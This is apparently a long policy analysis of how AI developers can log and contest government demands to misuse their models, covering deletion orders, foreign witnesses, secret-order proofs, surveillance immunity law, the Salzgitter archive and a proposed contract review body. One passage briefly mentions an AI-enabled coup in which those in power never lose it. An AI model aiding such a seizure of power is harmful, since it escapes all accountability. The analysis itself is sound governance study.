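Officials may also order a company to delete records, perhaps because a classified document has ended up on an unclassified system. The company should ask for that order in writing and have its lawyers check whether a pending case requires it to preserve the same records. Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, even if an official encouraged it.

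If the order is valid, the company can delete the text, leave its hash in the tree, and add an entry stating who ordered the deletion, when, and under what legal authority. The proofs for the other entries still work. An investigator can't recover the text from the hash but will know that something is missing and whom to ask. Software that allows no deletion would be simpler, but it would force the company to choose between breaking the law and abandoning the log.

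Officials may take custody of the record instead of deleting it, as they did with the court opinion that Yahoo's lawyer had to read at the Justice Department. A developer in that position needs an employee with a security clearance to compute the document's hash and log an unclassified entry with the date, the hash and the office holding the original. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that classification cover the content of a record but never its existence.

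The government may not accept this. American gag orders often forbid a company to reveal that it has received a demand, and officials might argue that even the hash of a classified document is classified. A company that sells to intelligence agencies should settle that point in the contract, before any such document exists. It will also have to pay for cleared staff and secure storage.

### Witnesses under the same law

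An order that silences the company can also cover its witnesses. If every witness is an American firm, one court can forbid them all to publish new roots or reveal old ones, so the company should choose witnesses in several countries.

An investigator needs only one trustworthy root to expose an altered log, so the odds are better than for an approval rule, which fails once enough keyholders give in. Suppose three witnesses each have a 20% chance of losing their copy or having to hide it. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three copies are unavailable is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one order can reach all three witnesses, that chance is at least as high as the chance that the order is issued.

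Syta and colleagues took this idea much further in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016). They worried that spy agencies could secretly obtain the signing keys of trusted services, such as those that distribute software updates, and use them to attack particular people. In their system, CoSi, a large group of witnesses must see and sign each statement before anyone's computer will accept it. An attacker with the key would have to show the forgery to the witnesses, any of whom might expose it. The prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. A witness's signature means only that the witness saw the statement and found nothing obviously wrong with it, so CoSi makes secrecy difficult but does not test whether the statement is lawful.

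An AI developer needs far fewer witnesses, and it shouldn't make them sign before every action. If no one can use the weights until a Swiss and a Canadian witness have signed, either country's government can stop the developer's work by ordering its witness to refuse. The company's own log server should issue the proof that releases a credential, and the witnesses can sign the new root within a day. This gives no foreign government a veto, though the company could still alter the log until the witnesses sign.

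Witnesses also hold only hashes, which can expose an altered log but can't restore a lost one. The company therefore needs to keep an encrypted copy of the log abroad in case its servers are seized. It can split the decryption key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. The government of the country where the copy is kept might demand the key, so the copy should contain decisions but not customers' conversations.

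### Proving something about a secret order

When an order is secret, the public usually has to trust that the judge, the agency and the company all followed it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Frankle and colleagues, describes a way to check some of this for sealed surveillance orders in American federal courts. A judge who approves an order publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which keeps the contents hidden but prevents the judge from changing them later. The agency publishes a commitment to what it requested, and the company publishes one to what it supplied.

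They can then use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could prove, for example, that it handed over no more than the order allowed, without disclosing the target or the order. The courts could also calculate joint totals, such as the number of orders of each kind, without showing one another their cases. The researchers' tests suggest this would be fast enough for the whole federal court system.

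The design would suit secret orders about AI models, but courts would have to adopt it. It also covers only demands that reach a judge. If an agency and a company dealt with each other informally, as happened with the exigent letters, they would publish no commitments, so the intake procedure has to come first. US law lets companies report secret national security demands only in broad numerical bands, so publishing a commitment whenever an order arrived might reveal too much. Publishing real and dummy commitments on a fixed schedule would avoid that.

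### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outsiders a view of its work that might make them useful keepers of records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use many of the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors.

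METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. The first two could easily cover a government demand, since the agency may be a customer and the company's response will have gone through its lawyers. METR can tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, and this right is valuable because it can alert people to a suspicious redaction.

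The redaction terms for one recent assessment were broader. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

METR's job is to assess the risks from AI models, and the announcement doesn't include keeping records of government orders. Anthropic could add that task by sending METR the log's roots and letting it compare entries with other company records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access to governance records, with full reports going to the board and sometimes regulators, and redacted ones to the public. The paper also cautions that audits cannot yet feasibly rule out serious deception by a company.

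Evaluators would be weaker witnesses against the state than against the company. METR is an American organization, so a US court could order it to hand over its records or keep quiet. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it also restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved. That is a sensible protection against leaks, but it means a gag order would have to cover only a few people.

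Funding could also compromise embedded evaluators. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support them, including with funding. An evaluator that depends on an agency's grant would be poorly placed to preserve evidence against that agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent administrator, which would at least avoid dependence on any one company or on the government.

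### The log as a target

Keeping these records is risky because officials can seize them and find out which keyholders refused. Stored conversations endanger many more people than the records do. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order lasted for months and covered people who had nothing to do with the newspaper.

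Keeping copies outside the company gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data through an exposed connection in May. The second attempt failed, and METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive. But an organization that holds confidential material from several AI companies will attract more skilled attackers. Giving outside witnesses only hashes of the records reduces this risk, because hashes are of little use to a thief.

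The company can make the log less dangerous by identifying keyholders by code numbers and leaving the list of names with outside lawyers. Officials would then need to demand the names separately, and the lawyers could contest that demand. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep objectors' names from the public, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it. A court can still order the lawyers to produce the list, and a keyholder who would face real danger if named should know that before joining the panel.

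The objection to keeping records is largely right for ordinary users' conversations. Officials can't seize what the company never stored, and a long archive of private conversations would help the kind of government these controls are meant to restrain. Short retention is better for these conversations, even though it loses some evidence of crime. Records of how the government itself uses a model should be kept longer, because the public may have no other way to learn about that use. Those records may also name people under surveillance, so the full text should stay in a protected government archive, while the developer and its witnesses keep only the hashes.

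## Whether the record leads to accountability

A log can survive for decades without anyone being held accountable for what it describes. Accountability requires a person or body outside the company to obtain the log and have the power to act on it. The conduct must also still be punishable by law. Even then, an immunity or a pardon can end the case.

### Getting hold of the record

Yahoo's fight over the 2007 surveillance directives produced an unusually full record, but JURIST's *Yahoo* (2014) explains that secrecy law barred the company from telling anyone about the demands. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the appeals court published an unclassified version of its ruling in January 2009. That version left out Yahoo's name, so the company's users could not know that the case concerned them.

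The court papers might still be secret if Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had not leaked documents in 2013 about PRISM, an NSA program that collected data from large internet companies. The leak made Yahoo look like a willing partner. Yahoo asked the court that year to unseal the case, and about 1,500 pages came out on September 11, 2014, six years after the ruling (The Next Web, 2014). Other papers stayed secret. The release allowed Yahoo's general counsel to say publicly that the company had fought what it considered "unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance" (quoted in Feeney, 2014).

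The release led to no penalties, as one would expect after two courts had found the directives lawful. It did let outsiders examine a ruling that the government had used to press other companies to comply, as The Intercept (2014) reports, citing the *Washington Post*, but by then those companies had been supplying data for years.

A developer under a secret order shouldn't count on a leak to reveal the order. It can ask the court at the outset to set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, and assign one of its lawyers to ask again.

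Even a body with legal authority over an agency may wait a long time for documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee repeatedly asked to see the president's authorizations for the NSA's warrantless surveillance and the legal opinions behind them. The committee first received them on October 9, 2007, almost two years after the press exposed the program, according to its report, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). It sent its bill to the full Senate 17 days later.

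### How written assurances became immunity

By then, customers had filed more than forty lawsuits against phone companies and other providers, seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, to conceal whether any particular company had helped. The companies could hardly defend themselves, because they couldn't produce a valid court order they had acted under or prove that they had refused to help.

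The committee read the letters that officials had sent the companies at regular intervals since soon after September 11, 2001. Every letter said that the president had authorized the activity, and all but one said that the attorney general had determined it to be lawful. The remaining letter covered less than 60 days and relied on the president's counsel instead. That letter almost certainly dates from March 2004, when the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the program and White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales signed in his place.

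The committee took no position on whether the program was legal. It concluded that the companies had relied on the letters in good faith, and worried that ruinous lawsuits would make other companies unwilling to help with lawful requests. Congress granted the immunity in July 2008. Under 50 U.S.C. 1885a, a court must dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies any one of five things:

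- The surveillance court ordered the help.
- The company had a written certification that the law recognizes.
- The company had a directive under one of the surveillance statutes.
- The help was part of a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, and the company had a written request describing it as authorized and lawful.
- The company did not help at all.

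The judge can reject the certification only if substantial evidence doesn't support it. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge must review the evidence in private and may not reveal which of the five grounds applied. Customers who lose their case therefore never learn whether the company helped to spy on them. A companion provision bars states from investigating or punishing a company for such help. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, upheld the immunity law and ended 33 suits.

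The fourth ground requires a letter stating that someone had determined the program was lawful, whether or not it was. This is awkward for a company that makes officials put demands in writing, because the document that lets a judge examine the order later can also prevent the people the order harmed from suing. An oral request would have been worse. It would have given the companies no immunity under that ground and the committee much less to read, and the correspondence would have contained no trace of Comey's refusal.

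The committee meant the fourth ground as a one-time response to the September 11 attacks. For anything later, a company needs one of the other grounds. The committee noted that companies are well placed to insist on proper documents before they help. Those other grounds may well protect AI developers, because since 2024 the law has counted as a provider almost any service with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, which probably includes a company that runs a chatbot.

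Congress did not block claims against the government itself, but they had little more success. In the best-known case, *Jewel v. NSA*, the courts found that the customers could not establish their claims without secret evidence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2022.

The Defense Production Act's liability protection has fewer conditions. 50 U.S.C. 4557 protects any person from "damages or penalties" for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order under the statute, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company doesn't have to get a certificate from the attorney general or show that it believed the order was lawful.

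The immunity covers only orders under that act, so a company that obeys an export-control letter must find protection elsewhere. It also doesn't cover anything the company does beyond what the order requires, which gives the company its own reason to record how each action matches the order's exact wording. Because the text mentions only damages and penalties, a court could probably still order the company to stop. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that the section provides immunity but not reimbursement, in a case brought by manufacturers of the defoliant Agent Orange who wanted the government to cover what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

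These protections apply only to people who comply with an unlawful order, but officials who issue one have other defenses. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and presumptive immunity for their other official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes, but a pardon does not cover state crimes or civil claims. Prosecutors must generally bring federal charges within five years, and that period had already passed for the earliest of the FBI's exigent letters when the second official report on them came out.

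### A verdict without a law

Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, became public in 2004. CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia contractor, had supplied interrogators there. Three Iraqi former prisoners sued the company in 2008, and their case, *Al Shimari v. CACI*, survived more than twenty motions to dismiss. The first trial, in April 2024, ended in a hung jury. That November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and other cruel treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

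The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, voted 2–1 to uphold the $42 million verdict on March 12, 2026, Just Security reports. The ruling alarmed contractors. According to a law-firm commentary published by Chambers, the ruling meant that a company could share the government's immunity only by proving that the government had specifically authorized the company's actions. Under that rule, a contractor with a precise record of its instructions would have been much better off than one that had relied on a general understanding.

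The verdict stood for less than six more months. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts over violations of international law. On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) against members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, who alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and detain them. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), judges can't create new kinds of claim under the 1789 law, and the separate Torture Victim Protection Act does not let victims sue those who aid and abet torture.

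The court left room for claims resembling three offenses recognized by eighteenth-century lawyers, including piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy because the company had pursued profit through cruelty in a place outside any other country's control. In March, the Fourth Circuit had compared CACI to modern-day pirates. On August 28 it rejected the argument and ordered the case dismissed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The men asked the Supreme Court on November 30 to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them.

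The plaintiffs had photographs, a general's investigation and their own testimony, and a jury believed them after twenty years. A change in the law, unrelated to the evidence, then reversed the verdict and ended the case in about two months. No logging system can protect a case from such a change. The ruling also removes a major legal risk for AI developers, because foreigners harmed by a government's use of a developer's model have lost one of their main ways to sue in American courts. They may still try claims under state law, as the Cisco plaintiffs are now doing.

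*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal from a former Google DeepMind researcher, cites the March ruling as a reason for companies to document how they review military and surveillance contracts. Incentives have changed so quickly that this argument is already out of date. The proposal also poses a problem for accountability, because a company lawyer would attend the review body's deliberations so that they counted as privileged. Plaintiffs could not obtain the record, but the company could release the parts that helped it.

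A judge might not accept this arrangement, since a lawyer's presence doesn't automatically make a business discussion privileged, and courts dislike selective disclosure. If a judge did accept it, the record would mainly protect the company. The proposal's yearly report on how often leaders overrode the reviewers' findings would serve employees better.

### West Germany's files

A small office in the West German town of Salzgitter is the best precedent for keeping a record until a different government can use it. The state justice ministers set it up in November 1961, three months after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, to collect evidence of killings, political convictions and mistreatment of prisoners in the East. *Zentrale Erfassungsstelle Salzgitter*, a 2011 research note from the German Bundestag, says the office normally had two prosecutors, two case officers and three typists.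 They gathered material on about 42,000 cases and kept a card index of 70,000 victims and 10,000 suspects.

Much of their information came from 34,000 political prisoners whom East Germany had expelled or whose freedom West Germany had bought. The office could not charge anyone and could only preserve evidence in case a suspect came within reach of a West German court.

That happened on a large scale after reunification in 1990. Prosecutors used the files in trials of border guards, and officials used them to vet East German judges and to clear people whom political courts had convicted. Hans-Jürgen Grasemann, former deputy head of the Salzgitter office, gives an example in *Die Zentrale Erfassungsstelle der Landesjustizverwaltungen*. In September 1988 a 19-year-old escaped across the river Elbe, and a guard then shot him in the back. East Germany's ruling party newspaper denied that the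 shooting had happened and asked what the Salzgitter office was for. A court in Lüneburg later convicted the guard of attempted manslaughter.

Many of the penalties were light. Berlin prosecutors charged 246 people over deaths and shootings at the Wall. Courts convicted 132, but most of the guards who had fired received suspended sentences. Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist leader, was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. His predecessor, Erich Honecker, went free in 1993 because he was dying of cancer. The Local's *East German victims lament lack of justice* reports that many victims' groups feel there has never been a true reckoning.

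Even these results required new law as well as the files. Parliament excluded the years of communist rule from the time limits for prosecution. Courts also rejected the argument that East German law had entitled the guards to shoot unarmed people trying to leave, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld that approach in 2001. The files were also incomplete. Salzgitter had recorded 201 deaths at the border and the Wall by 1989, but Grasemann writes that the count rose to 274 once investigators could read East Germany's own archives.

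Unlike the Salzgitter files, an American developer's log is within reach of the government it describes. Only a copy kept abroad has comparable protection, and the host country may come to find it inconvenient. In 1980, Honecker made closing the Salzgitter office a condition for better relations. By 1989, six West German states had withdrawn their funding, and the office survived because the federal government doubled its own.

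### Whether the prospect deters officials

A record could be useful before anyone opens it if officials hold back because they know it exists. A simple calculation suggests how much they have to fear. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a later government is willing to act, a 0.8 chance that the record survives until then, a 0.3 chance that no immunity or pardon blocks the case, and a 0.25 chance that the case then ends in a sanction. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they can be multiplied:

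0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.03

The official faces a 3% chance of a sanction. Without a durable log, the chance that the record survives might fall from 80% to 20%, which would lower the chance of a sanction to 0.75%. All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of a sanction |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| No durable log (survival 0.2) | 0.75% |
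| A log that always survives (survival 1.0) | 3.75% |
| Narrower immunities and fewer pardons (0.6 instead of 0.3) | 6% |
| A change of government is unlikely (willingness 0.05) | 0.3% |

A durable log quadruples the risk to the official, but further technical improvements add little. Once such a log exists, narrowing the immunities would raise that risk much more, and only legislators and courts can narrow them.

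Involving more officials does little to raise the chance that someone is sanctioned, because their cases would all depend on the same government, the same record and probably the same immunity. The chance that all three would allow a sanction is only 12%, so the chance that anyone is sanctioned can't be higher than that. If twenty officials each faced a 3% chance independently, the chance that at least one was sanctioned would be 46%.

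Research on ordinary crime suggests that a small chance of punishment does little to deter people, even if the punishment is severe. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. A 30% chance of one year in prison is therefore likely to deter more people than a 3% chance of ten years, even though the expected sentence is the same.

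The delay weakens the threat further. If an official discounts a penalty by 10% for each year before it arrives, a penalty ten years away has about 35% of its full weight, and the 3% risk feels more like 1%.

Nagin's conclusion rests largely on studies of policing and street crime, where an arrest may follow within minutes. The political scientists Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink studied cases closer to this one. In 2010, they compared about a hundred countries that had moved toward democracy or emerged from civil war, and found that those that prosecuted human rights abuses became less repressive than those that did not. But governments that choose to hold trials may already be more committed to restraint, so the trials may not explain the whole difference.

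The research gives some reason to keep records, because a log raises an official's chance of being identified much more than his chance of going to prison. An official who will almost certainly escape prosecution may still not want a future employer, a reporter or a congressional committee to read exactly what he demanded.

Grasemann offers some evidence that this happened in East Germany. Former prisoners said guards held back from mistreating them when they threatened to report it to Salzgitter after their release. Some people who had escaped over the border believed soldiers had deliberately missed them. East German lawyers said judges and prosecutors were told in training to ignore the office when making decisions. These are recollections gathered by someone who had worked at the office, and a soldier may have missed because he didn't want to kill anyone. The training is the strongest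 evidence, since a government has little reason to tell its judges to ignore an office that doesn't worry them.

A log deters officials only if they know about it, so a developer that wants deterrence should tell agencies, in its contracts and in its first reply to any demand, that it records who asked for what and keeps copies elsewhere. Some officials will respond by asking for less, and others by taking their request to a company that keeps worse records. A leader who has already done something serious may also decide that the record makes leaving office too dangerous.

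### If they never lose power

If the people who gave the order will never lose power, the first number in the calculation, the chance that a later government acts, is zero, and so the product is zero. The AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes would have this effect if it succeeded. Records might help to stop such an attempt early, while courts and legislators still had power, but afterwards nobody in the country could use them to hold those responsible to account.

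People are bad at judging whether a government will last. In 1984 the Social Democrats in the West German parliament called the Salzgitter office, which recorded East German abuses, "ineffective and superfluous", and the Wall opened five years later. But Salzgitter is famous because the East German regime collapsed. South Korea opened a similar archive on North Korean abuses in 2016, and the North Korean government is still in power.

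Much of a record's value doesn't depend on convicting anyone. For thirty years after the Second World War, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. Nobody went to prison, but Congress investigated this and other surveillance abuses in the mid-1970s, and the Senate Intelligence Committee credits those hearings with helping to produce the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Reform doesn't require a change of government either. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, while the president who had defended the program was still in office.

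Civil suits can matter to people who never collect any money. After the Fourth Circuit threw out the Abu Ghraib verdict, the plaintiff Salah Al-Ejaili said the most important part of the case was that an American jury had believed them, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). A log could similarly help a company's own staff. A keyholder who lost her job for refusing an informal demand could use its entry in an employment claim within months, whoever was in power.

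## Judging what the controls add

A control that stops a dishonest engineer may do nothing to stop a cabinet secretary, so a single grade for a company's controls would leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know. The table shows what the controls can still achieve against each of the five adversaries by forcing officials to use formal procedures, delaying them and leaving a record.

| Adversary | Formal process | Time | Record |
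|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, including a chief executive | Not needed: colleagues can simply refuse | Gives colleagues a chance to notice and object | Strong, unless the insider controls the log |
| Informal pressure | Strong: officials must find a legal power or drop the demand | Lasts until officials produce an order | Notes of what officials said, which they may dispute |
| Contestable order | Holds officials to the order's exact terms | Valuable if lawyers go to court at once | Strong: gives a judge reasons and dates to test |
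| Valid order | Confirms that the order is genuine | None that the company should seek | Shows that the company did only what the order required |
| Government that ignores the law | None | Hours at most | Useful only if a copy is out of reach and someone can later act on it |

A reviewer should ask the company to name the person, software or document behind each entry. Gaps in the bottom row are normal, but a gap in the row for informal pressure is harder to excuse, because an intake team and a rule against acting on phone calls cost little compared with securing a data center.

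### How many attempts the controls defeat

Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse a developer's models, and all of them would succeed if the company had no controls. Valid orders don't count, since the company ought to obey them. Suppose also that the controls defeat 60% of attempts by insiders, 40% of those that use informal pressure, 15% of contestable orders, and none of the attempts by a state that nothing can stop.

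These rates are illustrative. A three-of-five rule stops about 94% of requests when keyholders decide independently, but some insiders will bypass the rule and a chief executive can threaten the people who apply it, so 60% is more realistic. The rate for contestable orders is slightly above the 9% chance of rescue from an immediate court motion in the delay model, because officials sometimes withdraw an order themselves.

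| Source of attempt | Share defeated | Mostly insiders: attempts → defeated | Mostly the state: attempts → defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 60% | 50 → 30 | 5 → 3 |
| Informal pressure | 40% | 30 → 12 | 10 → 4 |
| Contestable orders | 15% | 15 → 2.25 | 25 → 3.75 |
| A state nothing can stop | 0% | 5 → 0 | 60 → 0 |
| Total | | 100 → about 44 | 100 → about 11 |

The controls are equally good in both cases, but they defeat four times as many attempts in the first. Even if a skeptic halved every rate in the first mix, the controls would still defeat 22 attempts, twice as many as in the second. Much of the dispute over these controls is therefore about who will make the attempts. A security engineer who deals with stolen passwords and careless contractors probably has something like the first mix in mind, while someone who worries about a president using AI to stay in power is thinking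 of the second.

Nobody knows the mix of insider and government cases. A company can count the insider requests its keyholders refuse and the calls its intake team logs, but not the attempts it misses. Public cases are also a poor guide, because Anthropic's conflicts with the government made headlines while most insider cases stay private.

The mix also affects where a designer should spend money. Raising the insider rate from 60% to 80% defeats ten more attempts in the first mix and only one more in the second. Doubling the rate for contestable orders, perhaps by keeping outside lawyers on call, defeats about two more in the first and four more in the second.

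A simple count treats every attempt as equally harmful. If a successful attempt through informal pressure does twice as much damage as one by an insider, a contestable order five times as much, and a lawless state twenty times as much, the controls prevent about 23% of the damage in the first mix and 2% in the second.

Officials will also retry some defeated attempts in another form. If they turn 4 of the 12 failed informal demands in the first mix into contestable orders, most of those will succeed, and the total falls from 44 to about 41. The change still has some benefit, because a court can review an order much more easily than a phone call.

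### A review body that advises

Some controls make a decision visible without stopping it. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, designed one in March 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. His proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, requires a person to exercise real control over each use of force. It also bars anyone from using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data, unless those people are already specific subjects of investigation.

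A seven-member review body would check government contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with public-sector customers, and one from a field such as law or ethics. Any contract that might breach a standard would go to the body before the company signed it. The body would have ten business days and could extend that by ten more. If it issued no finding or hold in that time, the contract could go ahead.

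If the body found a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive could still approve the contract, and they would have to explain the decision in writing. One clause requires this explanation before a new contract proceeds, while another allows 30 days. A company that adopts the plan should keep the first clause, because a leader who has already signed will mostly look for ways to justify the decision.

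Once a year, the body would tell the company's AI employees, but not the public, how many times leaders had overridden it. Leaders could dissolve the body only after giving the same employees 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches. Cutting the body's budget or leaving its seats empty would trigger the same notice, which would make it harder to weaken the body quietly.

The plan relies on employees to react to what they learn. Anyone assigned to a government project could ask whether it complied with the standards. If leaders had overridden a finding, the company could not require that person to keep working on the project. Many people could therefore each decide to refuse, and leaders can't easily hide a project that its own engineers are leaving. A binding order would still require the company to find other staff.

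The body would have one real veto, over removing the monitoring, usage records or suspension controls from a covered project. This is a form of multi-person authorization, and an order to the company could defeat it in the same way as other forms.

The plan does the most to force a formal process when a customer insists on "all lawful use", because the company would then demand the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. Officials would have to show their reasoning before the work began, although the Pentagon may well refuse.

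The timetable suits contracts better than orders. A ten-day review would fit within the usual deadline for answering a rated order under the Defense Production Act, but an extended review would not. An is-informed letter would take effect before the review body could meet. A developer that adopts the plan should add a much faster track for orders.

### How Google responded

Google neither adopted the plan nor formally rejected it. As Turner recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he had lunch on March 17 with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1, Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. More junior staff seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

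In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says the senior staff never got back to him. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke on April 27, and he left on June 9. This is one side's account, and Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto uses of its models.

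Turner deliberately made the plan depend on a single person. The chief scientist would appoint the members, could remove them with a written explanation, and could override their findings. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to form a startup, so the body would have faced its first succession within months. Under the plan, the chief scientist's powers would then pass to the body's chair. This keeps those powers from a hostile successor, but the chair would both lead the reviewers and rule on their findings.

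### Whether privilege protects the record

Turner's plan assumes that a company lawyer's presence would make the body's record privileged and that the company could release only the parts that help it, but neither is certain.

American courts protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A plaintiff could still question the reviewers about what a contract allowed and how the customer used the model.

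Many discussions have both a legal and a business purpose. Federal courts in California generally ask which purpose was primary. The D.C. Circuit applies a looser test. In 2014 it protected an internal investigation by the defense contractor Kellogg Brown & Root because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes. Turner's plan would have trouble meeting the California test because its aims include reassuring employees and protecting the company's reputation, most of the members are researchers, and the lawyer has no vote.

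Google would have had particular trouble persuading a judge. In its search monopoly case, the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to copy lawyers on sensitive messages so that the company could claim privilege. Judge Amit Mehta did not penalize Google, but he wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far it went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

Releasing only the helpful parts is also risky. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that deliberately discloses some privileged material in a federal case may have to disclose the rest on the same subject if fairness requires it.

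Accountability could be worse off if the claim succeeded. Only the company's general counsel could waive the privilege, so a reviewer whose warning leaders had ignored could not show it to a court. Future managers could keep an embarrassing record secret permanently. Congressional committees don't consider themselves bound by the privilege, but few disputes reach them.

The company would do better to record the reviewers' finding, the facts behind it and the leaders' reply in the ordinary audit log, and to claim privilege only for the lawyer's advice. Plaintiffs could then obtain the log entries, which is why the entries would be useful and why the company's lawyers may object.

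The plan's treatment of classified contracts is also overconfident. Under the plan, reviewers with clearances would write unclassified summaries for those without, and these would count as company documents that the government has no power to classify. That is right only if the summaries reveal nothing classified, because under US rules a paraphrase of classified information is itself classified, whoever writes it.

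### False reassurance

A company can adopt a responsible-looking structure that has little effect on what it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the work of organizational researchers, who call this decoupling. For example, a committee may have no influence, or staff may routinely bypass a binding policy.

Google's assurances gave anyone who believed them less reason to object while objecting might still have worked. In 2018 the company said it would not build AI for weapons, and Google DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post that announced new principles without the ban, and later said nothing about the principles had changed. In March 2026, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders would never sign an "all lawful use" deal.

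Reassurance can cancel out a control's benefits. In the second mix, about 89 of 100 attempts succeed despite the controls. If a company trusts its controls so much that it stores weights in more places or accepts riskier customers, and attempts rise by 12% as a result, as many will succeed as if it had never had the controls. In the first mix, attempts would have to rise by 79%. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous where the controls are weakest. A developer that tells lawmakers its weights need three approvals should add that a government can use a binding order to compel all three.

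### A single door

In *The New Writs of Assistance* (2018), the law professor Ian Samuel warns of a related danger in surveillance. He argues that phone and internet companies know so much about people that a government able to secure the companies' help gains far more power to watch anyone.

Good controls can make it easier for a government to get a company's help. If the company has one intake team, one approval system and one central log, officials can go to one place for everything they want. In a less organized company, they might first have to find out which engineer runs which server. But disorder also makes it easy for a friendly engineer to help officials secretly, as phone company staff did for the FBI. A centralized system is better as long as the company limits what officials can get through it. It can delete ordinary conversations early, avoid keeping models that refuse almost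 nothing, and decline to build a switch that turns off one customer's safeguards. Officials could still order the company to build the switch, but that would take longer and be easier to challenge than an order to use an existing one.

A company's control over a model can also provoke the government. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Turner's plan would require the supplier to monitor sensitive government projects and be able to suspend service within 72 hours. A company that followed it would have more power over a deployed model than Anthropic had over Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Officials have less to fear from the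 body's advisory role than from those technical powers.

### Rivals that accept the work

Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause that Anthropic had rejected, and pointed to its technical safeguards. Fortune reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms by early May.

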